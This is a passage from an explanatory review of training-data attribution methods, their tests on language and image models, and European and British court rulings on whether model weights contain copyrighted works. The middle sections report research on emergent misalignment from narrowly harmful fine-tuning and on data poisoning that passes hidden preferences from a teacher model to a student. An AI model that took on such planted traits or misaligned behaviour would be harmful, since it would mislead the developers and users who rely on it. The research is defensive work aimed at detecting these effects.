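The influence formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, with the loss curving upwards in every direction. Developers usually stop training a language model before it reaches a minimum, and its loss is often flat or curves downwards in some directions. The formula divides by zero in a flat direction, and the estimated effect has the wrong sign in a direction where the loss curves downwards.

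K-FAC avoids this by using a related matrix that can't have negative curvature and adding a small positive number, called damping, to the curvature in every direction. If the curvature is zero and the damping is 0.1, the method multiplies the gradient by 10 in that direction instead of by infinity. But Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier research in which such fixes made the formula estimate something other than the leave-one-out effect.

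Retraining is also partly random. Two models trained on the same documents in a different order end up with different weights and may give different answers. The effect of removing one document can easily be smaller than this difference, so even an exact leave-one-out experiment may not give a stable result.

Influence scores may still be useful despite these objections, because poor estimates of each document's effect can rank the right documents near the top. To test this, researchers need cases where they already know the right documents.

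### What happens when many documents teach the same fact?

Yu and colleagues made up functions that each always return the same answer, such as "f7", which always returns "v7". They had a language model write tutorials, reference pages and other documents about these functions, trained Qwen3.5-4B, an open model, on the documents, and then asked it for each function's output. Because the functions were invented, the model could only learn a function's output from the documents about it. The questions used wording and inputs that the documents didn't contain, so the model couldn't answer correctly by reciting a sentence.

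The researchers measured recall. If 50 documents describe a function, recall is the share of those documents that a method ranks in its top 50. With 50 functions, a random ranking would have a recall of 0.02.

| Method | 1 document per fact | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TRAK | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| TrackStar | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
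| Gradient similarity | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Part of TRAK's collapse comes from heavy compression, since this version reduced each gradient to 4,000 numbers. With 126,976 numbers, its recall fell less, from 0.97 to 0.51. Less training on each document may also have contributed to the decline, as well as the larger number of documents. The researchers kept the total number of training steps roughly constant, so the model saw each document 200 times when there was one per fact, but only 4 times when there were 50.

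The methods did even worse when the researchers added a one-line distractor for every real document. Each distractor copied the wording of the question and gave the same answer, but named a different function. EK-FAC's average recall fell from 0.59 to 0.06, and TRAK's fell to zero. BM25 still scored 0.96, because the distractors lacked the name of the function in the question.

To find out what had gone wrong, Yu and colleagues calculated a separate score for each token in a document. One problem was the loss. They compared the usual loss, −log *p* for a token with a probability of *p*, with the negative log-odds, −log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and showed that the gradients are related as follows:

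gradient of the usual loss = (1 − *p*) × gradient of the negative log-odds

When *p* is 0.99, the gradient of the usual loss is therefore only a hundredth of the other gradient. This makes thoroughly learned facts harder to trace, because the model often assigns high probability to the tokens that state them.

The second problem was that averaging scores over a whole document can hide the few tokens that state the relevant fact. Suppose five tokens in a 240-token document state the fact and score 4 each, while the rest score zero. The average over the document is 0.08, while the average of the ten highest scores is 2. In a real document, the other tokens have small positive and negative scores, which can easily shift the document's average by more than 0.08.

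Yu and colleagues therefore used the negative log-odds and averaged only the ten highest token scores. Across the six methods where they could compare this directly with the usual approach, the gain in recall ranged from 35 percentage points for TrackStar to 72 for gradient similarity. EK-FAC found almost every relevant document about the functions, even with distractors.

These gains are large, but they were smaller on a harder task in which the model had to learn rules, such as sending luggage with a red strap to one queue and other luggage to another. On that task, EK-FAC's recall rose from 0.19 to 0.55, compared with 1.00 for BM25. All the answers in these tests were a single token long, so it isn't clear how well the changes would work for paragraph-long answers.

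### Why word search can win without finding the cause

BM25 did so well here because the name of an invented function appears in both the question and the documents that define it. The researchers had also made sure these documents were the model's only source of information about the function. In ordinary training data, the documents that state a fact may not be the ones the model depended on.

Yu and colleagues tested this by removing documents and retraining. They used a language model with 300 million parameters, trained on 1.56 million fill-in-the-blank examples from an existing collection with labels showing which examples state each fact. They chose 50 facts that the model had learned during this training, and the labels identified 11,522 examples that stated them. Each method then selected the same number of examples to remove, and the researchers retrained the model without them.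 They measured how far accuracy fell compared with models retrained on all the data.

| Examples removed | Share of each fact's labelled examples removed | Fall in accuracy, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All labelled examples | 100% | 9 |
| BM25's selection | 76% | 15 |
| TRAK's selection, usual version | 13% | 8 |
| TRAK's selection, changed version | 24% | 40 |
| EK-FAC's selection, usual loss | 17% | 30 |
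| EK-FAC's selection, changed loss | 27% | 44 |

BM25 found most of the examples that stated the facts, but removing them reduced performance much less than removing the examples EK-FAC selected. Even removing every labelled example reduced performance by only 9 points. The model evidently learned much of the relevant information from other examples.

The model seems to have learned from some of those examples what kind of answer to give. Removing the examples that EK-FAC selected with the changed loss also lowered accuracy by 15 points on other facts of the same type, such as other people's birthplaces if the original fact was a birthplace. The selection therefore wasn't specific to the 50 original facts, although accuracy on those fell about three times as much.

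This experiment is a good reason not to judge an attribution method by how many supporting documents it finds, because the documents that caused an answer may not mention it. A developer investigating the cause may need those documents, while a journalist checking the answer needs a document that states it. BM25 may be the best tool for finding one.

### Retraining without the evidence

Sindlinger and colleagues tested attribution on models they trained from scratch. They chose a learnable property, such as a point of grammar, and removed every sentence they could find that contained it. They trained one model on all the data and another on the filtered data. If only the first model learned the property, it had presumably learned it from the removed sentences. The researchers then checked whether influence functions pointed to those sentences.

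The training sets ranged from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, and the models had 125 or 356 million parameters. These are tiny by current standards, but no earlier experiment of this kind on grammar had used nearly as much text. The researchers tested the models on pairs of sentences such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", checking which sentence each model gave a higher probability. In the models trained on the largest set, removing training sentences with words such as "himself" lowered accuracy on these pairs from 75 to 50 percent, which is no better than guessing.

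For each pair, they ranked training sentences by the difference between two scores:

contrast = influence on the correct sentence − influence on the wrong sentence

If a training sentence has an influence of 0.30 on the correct sentence and 0.28 on the wrong one, most of that influence probably comes from other things the two have in common, such as the boy and the injury. The contrast is only 0.02. The table gives the share of the top ten sentences that contained the property, for pairs that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong:

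| Example of a correct sentence | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "There are few cars" | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| "I'm not playing anymore" | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| "Which girls ran?" | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| "The boy hurt himself" | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

K-FAC performed best of the three on all four points of grammar. Many of the other sentences in its top ten were still relevant. For "The boy hurt himself", for example, a sentence such as "The boy hurt his knee" also teaches the model to match a pronoun to "boy". The researchers cite a concurrent study by Dai and colleagues that supports this interpretation. Removing such indirectly influential sentences lowered accuracy on grammar more than removing the same number of random ones.

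BM25, which searches for matching words, scored 100 percent on the sentences with "himself". This result means little, because the researchers had found the sentences to remove by searching for such words, and the two sentences in each pair differ only in one such word. BM25 did about as well as K-FAC on questions such as "Which girls ran?" and worse on the other two points of grammar.

Facts were harder to trace. At most 26 percent of the top ten sentences mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France, for models trained on Wikipedia, and at most 35 percent did for models trained on a collection of freely licensed texts. TrackStar did best, with K-FAC close behind. BM25 did worse than either, partly because it used the contrast between a correct sentence and an incorrect one. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so BM25 searched for sentences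 about France, whether or not they mentioned Paris. It improved substantially when it used only the correct sentence.

In the Wikipedia model, 66 percent of K-FAC's top sentences mentioned only one part of the fact. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute this to scaling every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name in a very short text as much weight as a long, informative passage.

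It was also difficult to make the model lose a fact. Sindlinger and colleagues removed every Wikipedia sentence they could find that mentioned both parts of a fact the full model knew. For less common names, they also removed the sentences that mentioned only one part. Of the 659 facts under study that the full model had answered correctly, the filtered model still got 398 right. The sentences stating a fact were therefore often unnecessary for a correct answer, though the filtered model may not have known all 398 facts, because the test was multiple choice and a model can favour a common answer.

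The contrast is another limitation, because it requires knowing the correct answer and having a suitable wrong one. Someone who asks where a chatbot's answer came from usually has no such pair. Ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone worked much worse for the sentences with "himself" and "anymore". Sindlinger and colleagues also trained only one model for each condition, so they couldn't measure how much the results varied between training runs.

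### Do the scores predict the effect of removing data?

A score should help find relevant sentences and also help predict what happens when a developer removes data. Dagli and colleagues tested such predictions on models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters, trained on up to 18 billion tokens. They divided the training data into 256 overlapping subsets and added up the scores of the documents in each. They then measured how well these totals predicted each subset's effect on the model's loss for 500 new texts, using a correlation where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

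LoGra, which compresses gradients and corrects for curvature, had correlations of 0.11 to 0.13. TF-IDF, a word-matching method similar to BM25, had 0.08 to 0.10. The researchers' own method, STRIDE, did best with 0.16 to 0.18, but even its predictions were weak. STRIDE learns how to adjust a model's activations to imitate extra training on a subset of documents, then works out which documents best explain the effects of all the subsets. It was about five times faster than LoGra at the largest size.

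Weak predictions can still be useful in practice. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to change how often models admit that they can't answer a question. In four open models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters, they used EK-FAC to pick the 2.5 percent of fine-tuning examples that should most encourage or discourage this behaviour. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had small, inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Keeping the questions but rewriting the answers changed the behaviour strongly in the intended direction, and usually more than rewriting the answers to random examples did.

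The scores were therefore useful for choosing which examples to change, but they did not predict the effect of deletion. In the experiment on 50 facts, by contrast, deleting EK-FAC's selection had a large effect. The results probably differ because a model learns a birthplace from relatively few documents, but can learn to admit ignorance from many kinds of text, including text it was trained on before fine-tuning.

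### What each method needs

The methods so far use only the text and, in some cases, the finished model. Other methods follow the training run, starting from the step in which the model trained on a document and estimating how each later step changed that document's effect. They don't need to assume that training reached a minimum, but they need saved copies of the weights from during training and a record of which documents the developer used in each step.

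These methods also have to match the rule the developer used to update the weights. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* that existing methods assume plain gradient descent, although developers almost always use AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and adjusts the step size for each parameter separately. They derived a version for AdamW and compared its scores with the true effect of leaving an example out of one training step.

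For GPT-2 at the lowest learning rate tested, the correlation rose from 0.48 to 0.84. For Llama 3.2 1B, it rose from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest rate, but only from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest. The learning rate sets the size of each training step, and the errors grow with larger steps and with the number of steps taken after the model trains on a document. A document from early in a long training run should therefore be especially difficult to trace.

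| Method | Training text | Weights | Record of the training run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMoTrace and BM25 | Yes | No | No |
| Gradient similarity, K-FAC, EK-FAC, TRAK and TrackStar | Yes | Final weights | No |
| Methods that follow the training run | Yes | Saved copies from during training | Yes |
| Retraining without a document | Yes | Starting weights | Yes, to repeat the run closely |

Only the developer can use most of these methods on a commercial chatbot, because outsiders have neither its weights nor its training data. Many developers of open models publish the weights but keep the training data private, so outsiders can't even search the data for words from an output.

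An author with access to such weights could still calculate the gradient similarity between her own book and a passage the model generated. But any text gets a score, even one the model was never trained on. A high score would mean that training on the book would make the passage more likely. To show that the developer had trained on the book, she would need other evidence, such as the training data itself or a long extract from the book that the model could hardly have produced without training on it.

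## What does interpretability add to tracing, and is there always a source to find?

The attribution methods described so far estimate how each training document changed the probability of a specific wording of an answer. This works better for studying why a model names a particular birthplace for Marie Curie than for studying why it flatters its users, because no single sentence captures flattery. With interpretability, researchers can instead start from a component inside the model, or a direction in its activations that represents a concept, and ask which training examples produced it.

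### From a component to its training data

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, traced two kinds of attention head in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. An induction head continues patterns that have already occurred in the text. If "Zagreb Airport" appeared earlier and "Zagreb" comes up again, the head makes "Airport" more likely. A previous-token head carries information from each token to the next one, and induction heads can build on its output. The method has three stages:

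1. **Find the component.** The researchers score every head on how strongly it shows the pattern and pick out the best ones.
2. **Score the training examples.** They use an influence function, but replace the loss on a query with a measure *f* of how well the head works, and include only the head's own parameters.
3. **Retrain.** They repeat part of the training with the high-scoring examples left out or duplicated.

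The score in the second stage is:

influence of *z* on the head = −∇*f*ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*)

The minus sign makes the score positive for an example that strengthens the head. Chen and colleagues calculated this score for every example in the part of training when the heads form. The highest-scoring examples for induction heads were full of repetition, such as XML files, LaTeX documents and strings like "AczgAczgAczg".

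Leaving out these examples, at most 10 percent of the total, delayed or weakened the heads. Duplicating them made the heads form sooner, while duplicating random examples had hardly any effect. This is better evidence than a list of plausible-looking documents, because the researchers retrained the models. But the heads ended up about equally strong with or without the intervention, and they kept developing even when the researchers ignored a random 95 percent of the examples in that stretch. The selected examples therefore affected how fast the heads formed more than whether they formed, and Chen and colleagues describe the fact that the heads eventually form as a collective property of the data.

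The particular documents also mattered less than their structure. The researchers used a language model to write programs that generate text with patterns similar to those in the 2,000 top examples for the smallest Pythia model. Adding this artificial text raised the induction scores of all four models by 10 to 16 percent.

The method misses any effect that a training example has on a head through earlier components. For models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, the researchers only read the top examples and did not retrain the models. An induction head copies from the prompt, so tracing its origin explains where the copying skill came from, not the source of any stored text.

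### From a concept to its training data

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much each training example contributed to the strength of a concept, such as "evil", in the model's activations, instead of to the probability of certain words. It represents the concept by a direction *v* in the activations, which can come from a sparse autoencoder or from a probe, a simple classifier that recognises the concept. The strength of the concept in a text is the dot product *v*·*a*, where *a* is the activation vector at one layer.

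They tested it on emergent misalignment, in which training on narrowly harmful examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. They fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on four datasets, including bad medical advice, insecure code and faulty solutions to maths problems. Half of the examples in each dataset were harmless. Then they ranked the examples, removed those at the top or bottom, retrained the models, and had another model rate how evil the answers were from 0 to 100.

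Concept Influence identified the responsible examples better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Training on all the insecure code gave a score of about 1, but training on the top-ranked part gave a score roughly ten times as high. One test answer about taking revenge also mentioned identity checks and free-speech law. Ordinary influence functions linked it to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while Concept Influence linked it to examples about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

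Vector Filter, which only calculates *v*·*a* for each training example, took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 seconds for Concept Influence. Another method, Projection Difference, subtracts from the Vector Filter score the strength of the concept in the answer the model would already have given. If a training answer has a strength of 5 and the model's own answer has 4.5, Vector Filter gives a score of 5 and Projection Difference gives 0.5. The lower score is more sensible because training on that example would change little.

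On a real collection of conversations, Vector Filter did best. A model trained on only the 5 percent of the data it ranked safest followed instructions as well as one trained on the full dataset, and its evil score was 0.8 instead of 2.3. But Vector Filter sometimes failed completely on the faulty maths data, presumably because incorrect maths doesn't look evil. All of these methods also require someone to name the concept beforehand and find a direction that represents it well.

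### Traits that no document displays

Sometimes nobody knows which trait to look for, and reading the data doesn't help. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a model that preferred owls generated lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists came to prefer owls too.

*GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) studies a similar problem using Phantom Transfer, a poisoned training dataset with a clean version for comparison. A teacher model with a hidden preference wrote the poisoned responses. The paper reports that its method, GradDiff, can identify the preference even when it isn't known in advance.

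Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), an AI-written satirical article about the post, gives more detail but is a weak source for the figures. It reports that the teacher liked Ronald Reagan, Catholicism, Stalin or the UK, and that GradDiff's labels were US politics, devotional language, Soviet history and British spelling. If that is right, the labels identify the subject but not that the teacher liked it. A related method that compares activations gave vaguer labels. When the researchers knew the trait, replacing the worst 1 percent of the poisoned responses with clean ones reduced how often the student mentioned the subject from 63 to 31 percent, while replacing random responses reduced it only to 61 percent. Barlark also reports that the methods were slow and expensive, and that the researchers consider the test unrealistically favourable. A developer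 would rarely have a clean version of every suspect document.

In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) trained models on lists of random numbers that no teacher had written. They estimated how much each number pushed a model towards naming a certain animal as its favourite, then trained again from the start while ignoring selected numbers. This changed the animal the model named. The numbers that worked differed between models, and even between training runs of one model with a different random start or data order, so a person could not find the cause by studying the lists alone. These findings are preliminary, but they suggest that a document's influence can depend on the model as much as on the text.

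Interpretability may still show what such data does to a model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* reports that, in two open models, students acquired their teachers' traits by learning a single vector that is added to the activations. So the data's effect inside the model can be simple even when its cause is spread over thousands of examples.

### When removing any one image changes nothing

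All these methods rank training examples, which is useful only if some examples matter more than others. In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, Dai and Gifford (2026) tested whether some do in diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing random noise.

Researchers normally have to retrain a model to find out what it would have produced without a certain image. Dai and Gifford avoided this by building a "diffusion ensemble", which averages the predictions of several diffusion models at every step. Each model is trained on a different part of the data, so they can remove an image's influence by switching off every model that trained on it.

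Switching off one image's components must not remove any other image entirely, so each image goes to a different combination of components. With four components and two per image, there are six possible pairs, enough for six images. If one image went to components 1 and 2, switching these off leaves 3 and 4, and every other image went to at least one of those. With 20 components and ten per image, there are 184,756 combinations, more than the 162,770 images in the study's largest dataset.

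The researchers generated a picture, then generated it again from the same noise with each training image removed in turn. They call the largest change the counterfactual radius. Across 24 ensembles trained on 256 to 162,770 images, the radius shrank by roughly the same factor with every tenfold increase in dataset size. They call this attribution decay. It also occurred when they removed every photograph of one person or every work by one artist.

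Dai and Gifford tested whether the radius shrank only because a single image is a smaller share of a larger dataset. They divided a collection of handwritten digits into 96 groups and removed one group at a time, so the share removed stayed at about 1 percent, and the radius still shrank.

The researchers also trained 24 conventional diffusion models on the same datasets, but only to compare image quality. The ensembles did about as well, apart from some blurriness with small datasets, so they are usable image generators. To test how removing an image affects conventional models, Dai and Gifford trained 1,282 of them on sets of 256 or 1,024 handwritten digits, nearly all with one image left out, and found the same decay. The direct evidence for conventional models therefore comes from tiny datasets of simple images, and the conclusion about commercial generators, which may train on a billion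 images, is an extrapolation.

"Unattributable" also usually means that a generated image hardly changes, whichever training image is removed. In a test with pure black-and-white digits, only 14 of 3,731 generated images stayed exactly the same whichever one was missing.

Resemblance turned out to be poor evidence of origin in large datasets. A model trained on 50,000 artworks produced a picture whose closest match was a view of Castel Gandolfo by the painter Thomas Jones. Removing all of Jones's works from the training data left the picture largely unchanged.

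In the press release *When AI art has no author* (WebWire, 2026), Dai argues that if removing a piece of data doesn't change the output, that piece didn't affect it. This goes too far, because removing one of two copies of a painting may change nothing even if removing both would change a lot. Dai and Gifford are more careful in the paper itself, where they suspect that the decay happens because large datasets contain the same information many times, and say that their results don't rule out tracing an image to a larger group.

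*‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find* (Yavuz, 2026) reports Dai's view that a model trained without David Hockney's *A Bigger Splash* could still produce something like it if the training data contained traces of it, such as parodies. The painting would then be the origin of the image in the ordinary sense, even though it was never a training example.

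### Does attribution decay apply to text?

Dai and Gifford didn't test language models, but they think other kinds of model probably show the same decay, because the redundancy is in the data. This fits Sindlinger and colleagues' finding that a model can often answer a question correctly even when its training data lacks the sentences stating the relevant fact.

Their measure would work differently for text. A short answer can stay the same even when its probability falls. If removing a page lowers the probability of "Warsaw" from 0.9 to 0.6, the model's most likely answer is still "Warsaw", although the page had an effect. A long answer can change a lot even if the removed document had nothing to do with the subject, because one different word near the beginning can alter everything after it. A study of text would probably have to compare probabilities or meanings as well as wording.

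Memorised text is the clearest exception to attribution decay. Dai and Gifford note that large image generators produce near copies of training images at a rate of around one in a million. Language models can reproduce whole passages when prompted with the right opening, and the wording is then strong evidence of which work the passage came from.

### Rare text with one origin

If redundancy causes attribution decay, information that occurs in only one document should remain traceable. In Yu and colleagues' experiments with invented functions, TRAK usually found the right document when each function had only one, but missed most of them when each had 50. Work by Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach, as described by Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI), is consistent with this. They found that the more often a fact appears in the training data of the open model OLMo, the harder it is to make the model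 forget it.

Even if the text is rare, the model must have learned it, which usually takes repetition. The model must also be unable to produce the text without having seen it, so a predictable pattern, such as the numbered arrows in Dentan and colleagues' example, doesn't qualify.

If a model can recite a novel that is on a thousand websites, the source of the recitation is a single work but not a single document. Dai and Gifford suggest that deleting duplicates, which developers often do to reduce memorisation, might make the remaining outputs easier to trace.

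### Tracing an ability to kinds of text

Abilities are at the other extreme from rare text. In *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 3 7B, whose training data is public. They scored about 5.7 million of 1.26 billion documents against questions from four tests. SocialIQA covers everyday social situations, ARC-Challenge covers scientific reasoning, and the other two cover knowledge of the social sciences and of science and technology.

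The scores of single documents were too noisy to interpret, so the researchers sorted the documents into 24 topics and 24 formats and averaged the scores within each of the 576 combinations, most of which had 10,000 documents. If a kind of text has a true effect of 0.2 and each document's score has a random error of about 5, the error hides the effect in any single score, but the average of 10,000 scores has a random error of only about 0.05. Averaging doesn't reduce an error that all the scores share.

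Very similar kinds of text mattered for three of the four tests, but different kinds mattered for SocialIQA, which tests social reasoning. Literature, social life and question-and-answer threads mattered more for SocialIQA, while documentation and technical writing mattered more for the others. The odd combination of literature and customer support scored highest for SocialIQA but had strongly negative scores for both knowledge tests.

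Matlin and colleagues then used unlearning, training the model further so that it got worse at predicting chosen documents. For each topic, they unlearned the documents with the highest scores for a test and, separately, random documents on the same topic. The study's project page, *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (2026), gives the median difference in damage:

| Test | Extra loss of accuracy from unlearning high-scoring documents |
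| --- | --- |
| SocialIQA | 1.60 percentage points |
| Science and technology knowledge | 0.20 |
| Social-science knowledge | 0.17 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 |

Only the SocialIQA result is clear. The result for social-science knowledge could easily be chance, and for ARC-Challenge the random documents mattered slightly more. Because the comparison keeps the topic fixed, it shows that the scores can identify important documents within a topic, but it tests the map of 576 kinds of text less directly.

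*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026), a later position paper by Matlin and several co-authors, acknowledges that unlearning is an imperfect substitute for retraining because suppressed behaviour can return. It also warns that the scores of individual documents don't add up to the effect of removing those documents together.

Sometimes a whole document is too large a unit for tracing an output to its source. The position paper describes an experiment by Coalson and colleagues, who traced toxic language in a small model. Removing the highest-scoring 10 percent of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10 percent. Removing half the documents reduced it by a third, but made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. When the researchers penalised about 2 percent of the tokens during training, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level, with little loss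 of fluency. Much of the toxicity came from short passages in otherwise harmless documents.

### How small can a source be?

One way to define the source of an output is as the smallest set of training text whose removal would change the output by more than the random variation between training runs. This set can be a single document, for example when the output is an obscure mayor's name, an invented fact or a distinctive passage that the model learned from the only document containing it.

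For other outputs, the source is a body of text. A recited novel depends on its copies and quotations, and a well-known fact depends on the many pages that state or imply it. It can be hard to decide which texts to include, because a model may also learn a fact from examples that don't state it, as in Yu and colleagues' retraining experiment. Some skills also depend on a body of text. Small models trained without words such as "himself" could not choose the right pronoun, and social reasoning in OLMo 3 seems to depend partly on certain kinds of writing.

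The most general abilities probably have no source much smaller than the whole corpus. Induction heads still developed when 95 percent of the examples were missing, and almost any large sample of ordinary text would teach a model basic word order.

Parts of a single sentence can come from different amounts of training data. If a model writes "The mayor of the village is Anna Novak", the name may come from one council web page, the knowledge that villages have mayors from thousands of documents, and the grammar from nearly all the training data. Attribution can identify the council page only if it measures the influence on the name, because a score for the whole sentence combines the influences on all three.

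## How do courts and regulators treat data that cannot be located?

Courts have begun to decide whether a model contains a copy of a particular work, and data protection authorities have begun to decide whether a model contains information about a particular person. They have to decide before researchers have found the parameters involved, so they have relied mostly on what models output and on general evidence about how training works.

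Lemley and Cooper count more than a hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI and copyright. Most challenge the copying that developers do to train a model, and a growing number challenge its outputs. Until November 2025, courts and litigants paid little attention to whether the trained model itself contains copies. This could matter a great deal, because if the weights contain a copy of a novel, anyone who downloads them makes another copy.

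### Lyrics and melodies in Munich

GEMA, which manages the rights of songwriters and composers in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. ChatGPT had reproduced much of them in response to simple prompts. On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court held that the model itself contained reproductions of the lyrics. The judges compared the lyrics with the outputs and considered the texts too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. Nobody can read the lyrics by looking at the weights, but the judges held that a copy can exist even if people need technical help to perceive it. OpenAI has announced an appeal, according to Wolters Kluwer's *EU copyright law roundup*.

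The same chamber went further on 31 July 2026, in a case against Suno, an American company whose software turns short prompts into songs. According to a summary published by Conventus Law, GEMA's claim covered six compositions, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young", but not their lyrics. To test the model, GEMA entered each song's lyrics, title and a style tag, with no information about melody, harmony or rhythm. Some outputs still had the original melody. Lyrics restrict where the stressed notes fall but don't determine the tune, so the court concluded that the melody must have come from the model.

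Suno objected that GEMA had provoked the matches, partly by entering the same prompt between 4 and 176 times. The court replied that repeating a prompt doesn't steer the model, because the input, the parameters and the probabilities all stay the same. This is right, although repetition does make a coincidental match more likely. If an unrelated tune had a one-in-a-million chance of matching on each attempt, the chance of a match over 176 attempts would be only about 0.02 percent. Repetition therefore hardly weakens the evidence when the match is to a long, distinctive melody, but it might when the match is to a tune of a few notes.

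Suno also argued that its model's parameters couldn't hold even 1 percent of the training data. The court answered that GEMA's claim covered only six works, and that models tend to retain works that appear often in their training data. The capacity estimates by Morris and colleagues suggest that the court's answer is sound, at least for language models.

Suno also objected that a reproduction requires a stable, addressable storage state that someone can access repeatedly and independently of context. If the court had agreed, GEMA might have had to show where in the weights each song was. Instead, the court considered the condition met for anyone with full access to the parameters, and added that the law doesn't require repeatable playback anyway. It compared the model to a progressively stored JPEG, which scatters the information about an image through the file, and to an MP3, which discards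 detail that listeners wouldn't hear.

These comparisons show that a copy can be scattered and imperfect. But a program can rebuild the whole image from a JPEG without a prompt, and deleting the file removes only that image. A generative model needs a prompt, may return the melody only occasionally, and probably uses many of the same parameters for other music.

The unreliability did matter for another part of GEMA's claim. GEMA relied partly on a right that covers works people can access whenever they choose. The court found no infringement of this right because a user might need 176 attempts. It instead held Suno liable under a broader right, reasoning that offering the model keeps the songs ready for retrieval.

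EU law has an exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy works to analyse them automatically. The court held that this exception can cover the copies a developer makes while preparing training data, but not the songs a model has memorised. It said that if current technology can't prevent memorisation, the exception doesn't cover training on protected works at all. The court applied American law to the training, which took place in the United States, and left open whether the weights contain reproductions under that law.

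The Suno judgment was not yet final on 7 September, when The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reported that Suno still had time to appeal. The court left for a later stage the question of whether its order covers newer versions of the model. Newer versions have different weights, so evidence that an old version memorised a song doesn't prove that a new one did.

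### Getty Images and Stability AI

A week before the first Munich judgment, the High Court of England and Wales reached the opposite conclusion about Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image generator. According to the guest post *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, the court found that the model did not "store or reproduce" images belonging to Getty Images, and that the weights of each version had never contained an infringing copy.

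Getty had dropped its main copyright claim during the trial. It still claimed that Stability had brought an infringing copy into the United Kingdom, in the form of the model. Getty argued that the weights were an infringing copy because creating them in Britain would have infringed its rights, whether or not any images remained in them. The judge disagreed, holding that something that has never contained a copy can't be an infringing copy.

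According to The Freelance, the Suno ruling directly contradicts the English ruling in Getty's case. The two courts described the contents of weights in incompatible ways, but they also had different evidence. In Munich, GEMA presented outputs that matched particular songs and asked the court to infer that the model had stored them. Getty's argument was about how the model came to exist, which is closer to the question of origin than to what the weights hold. The English finding is therefore weak evidence that image generators in general contain no copies, especially since large ones occasionally produce near copies of training images. Wolters Kluwer reports that Getty has received permission to appeal.

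India has also had its first decision on training a language model on copyrighted material, in a case that the news agency ANI brought against OpenAI. *Not Memory, Just Retrieval* (Srinivas and Vinu, 2026) describes the decision, by Justice Amit Bansal of the Delhi High Court, as a narrow escape for OpenAI. A ruling about training doesn't necessarily settle what a finished model contains, because a developer can copy a million articles into a training set and end up with a model that has memorised none of them.

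### The opinion in *Like Company v Google*

The Court of Justice of the European Union could resolve some of this disagreement, at least within the EU. Its first case on generative AI began when Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over its chatbot Gemini. A user had asked Gemini to summarise an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, notes that the summary gave the dimensions of a special pool, which the article never mentioned.

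Gemini can fetch web pages while it answers a question, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation. A fetched article is an ordinary document with a web address, so a court can consider whether Google copied it without deciding what the model's weights contain. But the wording of an answer doesn't always show whether it came from a fetched page, the model's training or perhaps a guess.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) summarises the opinion that Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges, delivered on 3 November 2026. He considers the questions about training hypothetical, partly because nothing shows that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He also says that the text and data mining exception generally permits training on protected works. For the chatbot's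 answers, he suggests asking whether they reuse an article's form of expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. Publishers' rights over that expression do not extend to the facts.

The full *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) has a subsection on "the trained model in itself", under a heading which states that using works for training involves acts of reproduction. That heading also covers the training itself and the stages before it, so it doesn't establish that Szpunar regards every finished model as a copy. He warns that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are only provisional. The opinion does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule and could decline to address training at all.

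In the Hungarian case, Like Company would have to show that its articles were in the training data before the question of storage arose. GEMA had to prove only that the model retained the six songs, because Suno did not dispute that it had trained on them.

### Should ease of extraction decide the matter?

American courts have generally rejected the argument that a model infringes copyright simply because its developer trained it on protected works. As of mid-2026, they had not decided whether a model contains a copy of a work it has memorised. Lemley and Cooper predict that, under current law, courts will most likely treat a model as containing a work only if people can easily get the work out of it. They consider this functional approach unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented AI companies in several of the relevant cases, though he had no clients by July 2026.

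Under this test, Llama 3.1 70B would probably contain a copy of the first *Harry Potter* book, which Cooper and colleagues extracted almost in full, but not one of *Sandman Slim*. A court might still disagree about *Harry Potter*, because the researchers used a search that most chatbots don't offer their users.

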